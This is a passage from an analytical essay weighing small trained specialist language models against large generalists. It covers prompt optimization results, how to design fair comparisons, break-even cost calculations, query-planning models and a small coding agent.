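| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, keeping private details from an outside model | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
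| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA used most of its attempts to choose between prompts, and found its best prompts with only 79 to 737 training attempts.

None of these tasks involves a scientific simulator, and GRPO helped unusually little on them. Its 24,000 attempts produced an average gain of 3.7 points, compared with 65 points from 14,080 actions on neutron guides. On AIME, the task where GRPO helped most, it beat GEPA by 6 points. Prompt optimization may therefore work best when a model mainly lacks instructions and worst when it needs practice.

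Later results are less favourable to GEPA. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports that GEPA tends to underperform reinforcement learning, possibly because a few large changes to a prompt explore less than many small changes to the weights. In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a simpler prompt optimizer matched GEPA with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer attempts. But on a customer-support task with tool calls, neither improved on the starting score of about 75.5%, because every change to the prompt disrupted the sequence of calls. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to a model that reviews tool calls before they run. Scores rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on requests that needed a tool and from 87.6% to 90.4% on requests that didn't, but the prompt became about 4.5 times as long.

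The most important GEPA result for the argument about specialists concerns GPT-4.1 Mini, a generalist from 2025 whose weights Agrawal and colleagues could not change. It averaged 53.0 on the same six tasks without practice and 65.2 with a GEPA prompt. By the "gap closed" measure introduced at the start, GRPO closed 47% of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the unpractised GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA closed 123%, which put the small model ahead, but only because the generalist had not practised. When both models had practised with GEPA, the small model's gain covered only 48% of the gap to the generalist's 65.2.

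Prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0 without further changes. A laboratory could therefore run thousands of attempts on a small model and use the resulting prompt with a large general one.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested GEPA on a task closer to engineering, writing fast programs for an AMD chip. GPT-4o (May 2024) could revise each program up to ten times using error messages and timings, and its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. With GEPA, the average rose to 30.52%. They optimized the prompts on the same programs they scored, so this, like the rocket study, was a search for good answers to known problems and doesn't show that the prompts would help with new ones.

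The general models also seemed to benefit from feedback when designing rockets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best altitude score was 69.69 from ten separate designs and 74.79 when it saw the results of its earlier designs. Simonds concludes that the models learned from the feedback, but the second score is the best of three runs, so the model had up to three times as many chances to score well.

None of the studies in the table trained the generalist's weights, which would have allowed the most direct comparison. The nearest evidence comes from specialists of different sizes trained on the same task. Larger equation solvers gained more from training, but a larger Simulink specialist did hardly any better than a smaller one. A trained generalist might therefore far outperform a small specialist on some tasks and gain almost nothing from training on others.

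### A fair test

A fair test should limit the simulations used in training and in testing separately. Ding and Do's specialist used 14,080 simulations in training and up to ten per problem in the test. Spread over the 300 test problems, training adds about 47 simulations per problem, for a total of up to 57. Coordinate descent, the best of their classical optimizers, solved 73.7% of the problems with 30 simulations each, so it would probably have beaten the specialist if allowed 57. With 30,000 problems to solve, training would add less than half a simulation per problem, and the original limit of ten would be about right. The researchers should therefore state how many problems they expect the specialist to solve and report results at several limits.

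The test should compare:

- the small model before training, with one attempt and with hundreds
- the specialist, trained with at least five random seeds
- the strongest generalists available on the day of the test, without practice
- the same generalists after prompt optimization, with the specialist's practice budget
- several methods that use no language model

For a fair comparison, all the models need the same tools, instructions, number of turns and access to error messages. *RLPE* (2026) matches the instructions well, giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the same ones used to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also runs GEPA at its largest standard budget. A comparison that copies the generalist's score from an earlier paper is much weaker evidence. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter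 model to 75.8% with ordinary GRPO on simulated household tasks, against 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). The Gemini figure came from previous reports, and the paper warns against treating the two as a matched comparison.

A comparison needs more than one classical optimizer as a baseline, because their results vary widely. With 30 simulations per problem on neutron guides, random search solved 20.0% and Nelder–Mead solved 40.0%, both far below coordinate descent. Someone who had tried only random search would have concluded that the task was far beyond classical methods. The optimizers must also obey the same rules as the models. In early tests, McStas's own version of Nelder–Mead ignored the limits on guide width and proposed a guide 2.1 metres wide. The other baselines should include the best fixed design, a rule that copies numbers from the prompt, and the solution to the most similar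 training problem.

The test problems should come in three sets: new problems within the training ranges, problems outside them and problems from a related family. The researchers should set tolerances before they see how any competitor performs. At the least, they should avoid setting them by testing only the small model, which is what Ding and Do did. They should choose the final version of the specialist using problems that don't count towards the result, and grade successful designs again with fresh simulation seeds. Ding and Do once found that the best of 30 noisy evaluations fell short of its target when they simulated it again.

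Several training seeds are necessary because two neutron runs that differed only in their seed finished almost eight points apart. That gap implies a standard deviation of roughly 5 points per run, so the average of five runs would be uncertain by about 2.4 points. The researchers should report every run as well as the average, because the two pooled neutron runs scored 55.0% and 2.3% on the chopper problems, and their average would be far from both. Scores on individual tasks can also vary more than the overall score. Over three seeds, the household model's standard deviation was 1.0 point overall but 8.5 points on one type of task.

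The number of test problems matters just as much. The neutron specialist and the optimizer that started from the optics formula differed by 4.3 points on 300 problems, and on 105 of those problems one succeeded where the other failed. At that rate of disagreement, a test would need about 1,500 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. NeutronGym can easily generate that many, but SimuVerity has 101 tasks, so it could reliably detect only much larger differences.

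## When training a small model pays

The number of problems a specialist will solve also determines whether it is worth training. Training costs money once, while the saving comes in small amounts with each problem solved. The break-even number of problems is

$$N = \frac{F}{C_{\text{large}} - C_{\text{small}}}$$

where *F* is the fixed cost of building the environment, making the training data and training the model, and each *C* is a model's cost per successful result. If the specialist's cost per success isn't lower than the generalist's, training never pays.

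Suppose a verifier is available when the model is in use, so the model can retry until it succeeds. If each attempt costs *a* and has an independent chance *p* of success, the model needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

$$C = \frac{a}{p}$$

If a generalist costs 10 cents per attempt and solves 98% of problems, and a specialist costs 1 cent and solves 77%, each success costs 10.2 cents with the generalist and 1.3 cents with the specialist. These prices are invented, but the success rates are about those on neutron guides. The specialist saves 8.9 cents per solved problem, so if *F* is $10,000, or 100 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it breaks even after about 112,000 problems. At 1,000 problems a week, that would take more than two years.

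The price of 1 cent also assumes that the specialist's graphics card stays busy. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) reports using eight B200 cards for 43 hours, which works out to about $2.90 per card-hour. At that rate, a card must handle 290 attempts an hour for each to cost 1 cent. Below 37 attempts an hour, the specialist costs more per success than the generalist. Someone with a few dozen problems a day would have to rent the card for only an hour or so at a time, or use one they already own.

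### Sending failures to the generalist

Retries are rarely independent. At the other extreme, the specialist always solves the same 77% of problems and never solves the rest, so the remaining 23% have to go to the generalist. If the specialist gets one attempt at each problem, the average cost is

$$a_{\text{small}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{large}} = 1 + 0.23 \times 10.2 \approx 3.3 \text{ cents}$$

The saving falls to 6.9 cents and the break-even number rises to about 146,000 problems. If the user doesn't know which problems are hopeless and allows three attempts before giving up, the cost rises to 3.8 cents and the break-even number to 156,000. These figures assume that the generalist does as well on problems the specialist fails as it does on others, which is probably optimistic.

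The neutron specialists fall between the two extremes. Ding and Do's two training runs together solved about 89% of the problems, so a second specialist could solve about half of what the first one missed. Trying this second specialist before the generalist would lower the average cost to about 2.4 cents.

Routing and Nambiar's low-cost banking system both need a way to recognise failures. Without a verifier, the user in this example would accept 21 more wrong answers per hundred attempts from the specialist than from the generalist. The specialist saves 9 cents per attempt, but errors cancel out those savings if the average undetected error costs more than about 43 cents.

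Expensive checks also favour the generalist, because the specialist needs more of them per success. At these prices, the specialist loses its advantage once a check costs more than 32 cents. Simulating a neutron guide costs far less than that, but a two-hour stent simulation may well cost more. Model calls are also a small part of the cost of redesigning a stent. GPT-6 Astra's calls cost $19.44 for the whole run, so even a specialist that cost nothing to run would have to redesign more than 500 parts to recover $10,000.

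### Bansal's query planner

A database program has to decide in which order to combine tables, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of tables. Postgres chooses by estimating how many rows each step will produce, and a bad estimate can lead to a slow plan. In September 2026, Bansal trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose better plans. The model reduced latency by 44.7% over 113 queries that each combine many tables. (The "81% faster" in the title is the same result, since 1/(1 − 0.447) is about 1.81.)

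Before training, the small model could not produce a plan for 99 of the 113 queries, so reinforcement learning would have had few attempts to reward. Bansal therefore first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate about 500 runs of GPT-6 Astra on planning tasks, then used reinforcement learning on the measured run times.

Timings are noisy, partly because Linux keeps recently read files in memory and several copies of Postgres on one machine compete for that memory. Ordinary GRPO can magnify chance differences in timing into full-sized updates, so Bansal built a test setup that reduces the competition for memory and designed a variant of GRPO for noisy rewards.

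Bansal used only a rented machine with two H100 cards for the model and the training program, and a computer on Bansal's desk to run four copies of Postgres. At $2.90 per card-hour, the rented machine would cost about $140 a day.

This specialist saves database time, so its break-even point depends on how much the database is used. If a server costs $1 an hour and spends all its time on queries like these, cutting that time by 44.7% saves about 45 cents an hour. Recovering $10,000 would take more than two and a half years on one server, but about nine days on a hundred.

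The model also takes time to write its hint. *SEFRQO* (2025) describes another fine-tuned model that gives hints to Postgres, and restricts it to long-running queries for this reason. If writing a hint takes two seconds, a query has to run for at least 4.5 seconds before a 44.7% reduction in its running time makes up for the delay. But companies often run the same query repeatedly, and reusing a stored hint takes almost no time. If the query runs 100 times, the threshold falls to 45 milliseconds per run.

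### Generalists as query planners

The closest published result for frontier models comes from Databricks, a data-processing company. In *Are LLM agents good at join order optimization?*, Liang, Marcus and colleagues had an agent choose the order in which to join tables, using a frontier model without extra training. The agent improved on the Databricks optimizer in 80% of cases. According to *LLM for join order*, a commentary on the study, it sped up the 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark by a factor of 1.288 on average. It also did better than a Bayesian optimizer and than the Databricks optimizer when given the exact row counts. Bansal's factor of 1.81 is larger, but it is measured against Postgres, whose default plans may leave more room for improvement.

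In *Making Databases Faster with LLM Evolutionary Sampling*, Erol, Hao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 (August 2025), without further training, to search for better plans for DataFusion, another query engine. GPT-5 reads the engine's own plan and proposes small edits, such as swapping the two sides of a join. A program runs each edited plan, checks that it returns the same rows and times it. The search tries 20 plans per query over four rounds, and later rounds build on earlier ones.

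In one case from Together AI's *Using LLMs to optimize database query execution*, GPT-5 moved a date filter to an earlier step, which cut a sales table from 15.1 million rows to 2.9 million before the engine joined it to another table. The best speed-up over 240 queries was 4.78 times, but the median was only 1.05 to 1.12 times, depending on the search method and the set of queries. Drawing 20 separate plans and keeping the fastest worked about as well on the typical query.

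The model calls usually cost only a few cents per query. At five cents, $10,000 would pay for searches on 200,000 different queries, so a specialist would be hard to justify on price. Timing the plans costs more. Erol and colleagues time each plan 50 times and keep the fastest result, because noise mostly slows queries down, so twenty plans need up to 1,000 runs. A speed-up of 1.10 saves about 9% of each later run, so the query would have to run roughly 11,000 more times to recover the database time spent on the search. That number would fall if each plan were timed fewer times or if the search used a small copy of the database. Erol and colleagues found that the improvements generally carried over to larger databases.

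A trained planner needs no search when a new query arrives, so it makes most sense for a company with many different slow queries that each run only a few times. For repeated queries, software that uses no language model is also an alternative. *Ultron* (Nakandala, Korlapati and colleagues) describes a Databricks system that records what happened when a query last ran and uses this to improve the next plan. In production, it reduced the median latency of the joins it could work on by 25%, and it adjusts about 23% of all joins.

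### Costs that papers leave out

Computing is often the smallest part of the fixed cost. At $2.90 per hour for a B200 card, training the neutron specialist would cost about $10, each equation solver $550 to $1,100, and the quantum specialist's reinforcement learning about $2,200. These are probably overestimates, since the researchers used older cards. In *PocketRL*, Du (2026) reduced the memory that reinforcement learning needs by 84% and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090, a gaming card, for $4.71. Fees for outside services can be higher than computing costs, as with the live web searches that Ai2 replaced with a local copy.

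Most of the cost of training a small model is labour. Someone has to write a program that generates problems, look for loopholes in the scoring and find out why runs fail. Zhu and colleagues needed experts to verify the training data for their database-query model. Papers usually report the successful run, but Ding and Do discarded several versions of their neutron tasks, and one of their pooled runs failed because of its random seed. Twenty failed neutron runs would cost about $200 in computing, but diagnosing them could take an engineer weeks.

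The break-even calculation should include in *F* only the part of this labour that training adds. A generalist also needs tools to operate the simulator, and a verifier if it is to retry.

Generalists may also reduce the cost of building specialists. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour and can choose and train models, label data and debug whole systems. If it could do the 100 hours of work in the example, *F* would fall from $10,000 to $600, and the specialist would break even after about 8,750 problems, including the cost of sending its failures to the generalist. Paying an engineer to check the work would raise both figures.

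Tools also change after training. A new version of a simulator may rename a parameter or change a default setting, and a large general model may need only a new page of instructions. If adapting the small model takes 20 hours of an engineer's time, worth $2,000, it must solve about 29,000 problems per version to recover that cost.

The generalist's future price is the hardest cost to predict. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Less than four weeks later, Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* that a cheaper model nearly equalled it. In the example with routing, halving the generalist's price raises the break-even number from 146,000 to 341,000 problems, and an eightfold fall removes the saving. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly the same on BioMysteryBench but differed about eightfold in price.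 Cheaper graphics cards would also reduce the specialist's running costs, but not the fixed cost, which its owner has already paid.

### Learning with and without a teacher

Bansal's planner was trained on output from GPT-6 Astra, and Zhou and colleagues' tool-choosing models on output from Llama 4 Maverick. The fixed cost of training a small model therefore includes the fees for running the larger one, although 500 runs at a hypothetical $1 each would add only $500. Secrecy may be a bigger problem, because a company that can't send its designs to an outside provider can't have that provider's model write training examples from them either. It would need to use invented examples or an open model that it can run itself.

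Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B as a coding agent without showing it any solutions from a stronger model. They used only reinforcement learning on about 1,500 programming tasks. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 39.4% to 61.5%.

TaskPilot adjusts the difficulty of each task to the small model's current ability. A task-writing model takes a real software project and writes a problem description, a correct solution and hidden tests. The small model then tries the task several times. In the first four of five rounds, TaskPilot aimed for tasks that the small model solved about half the time, and rewrote or discarded the others. One task concerned finding the narrowest interval that contains a given share of the data. The small model always failed when the description didn't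 specify whether the endpoints counted, and always succeeded when the description named the faulty method and the error. It succeeded 50% of the time when the description defined the endpoints but didn't reveal where the fault was.

Choosing tasks that the model sometimes solves is an alternative to giving partial credit. Kim and colleagues gave no reward for failed attempts, but their choice of such tasks meant that very few groups of eight attempts had identical outcomes.

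FrogNano benefited from having a stronger model write its training tasks, though it did not need one to imitate. Progress slowed in the fifth round until Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger task-writing model and aimed for harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues got their largest improvement from simplifying the tools, before any training. With the first set of tools they tried, the small model solved 8.3% of the problems, and about 96% of its attempts ran out of turns. With five simpler tools, it solved 37.2%. That gain of 29 points is larger than the 22 points from reinforcement learning. The change made no difference to the score of a larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, which was 66.5% with both sets. Simpler tools are therefore worth trying before training a small model.

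Some of the skill carried over to an unfamiliar interface that offered only a command line, where training raised the score from 43.8% to 56.4%. FrogNano's lead over the untrained model also didn't shrink when both had eight attempts, so training seems to have done more than make existing successes more reliable. But eight attempts are far fewer than the 128 or 256 that Yue and colleagues used to test this.

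Kim and colleagues describe FrogNano as competitive with GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. They used SWE-bench Verified to choose between versions of the model, so the 61.5% may be slightly too high. On SWE-bench Pro, which they kept for testing, FrogNano solved 37.6%, about the same as models six to eight times its size, at a quarter of the cost. They warn that a qualified developer must review every patch, since a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong or insecure. The specialist in the earlier example lost its advantage at 32 cents, and a review costs far more than that, so a more accurate generalist may be cheaper overall.

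### Privacy, speed and offline use

A laboratory may want a small model even if it never recovers the cost, because unpublished designs, patient records and company databases can then stay on its own computers. With methods like Du's, even the training can take place there. A laboratory with a powerful server could get the same privacy from a large open generalist, but one with a single desktop card needs a small model.

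FrogNano also suits limited hardware because it can summarise its earlier work when its context (the text it can read at once) fills up. This let it do as well with a context of 64,000 tokens as with the usual 131,000, which roughly halves the maximum memory the context needs.

The model's speed matters most when the tool itself is fast. With neutron guides, nearly all the waiting comes from the language model, so a smaller model can shorten it. With a stent, the tool is slow enough that saving a few seconds on each answer makes no practical difference.

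A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship or in a secure laboratory, and no provider can change or withdraw it. But an offline specialist can't send the problems it fails to solve to an online generalist, so in the example a person would have to deal with the 23% that it never solves.
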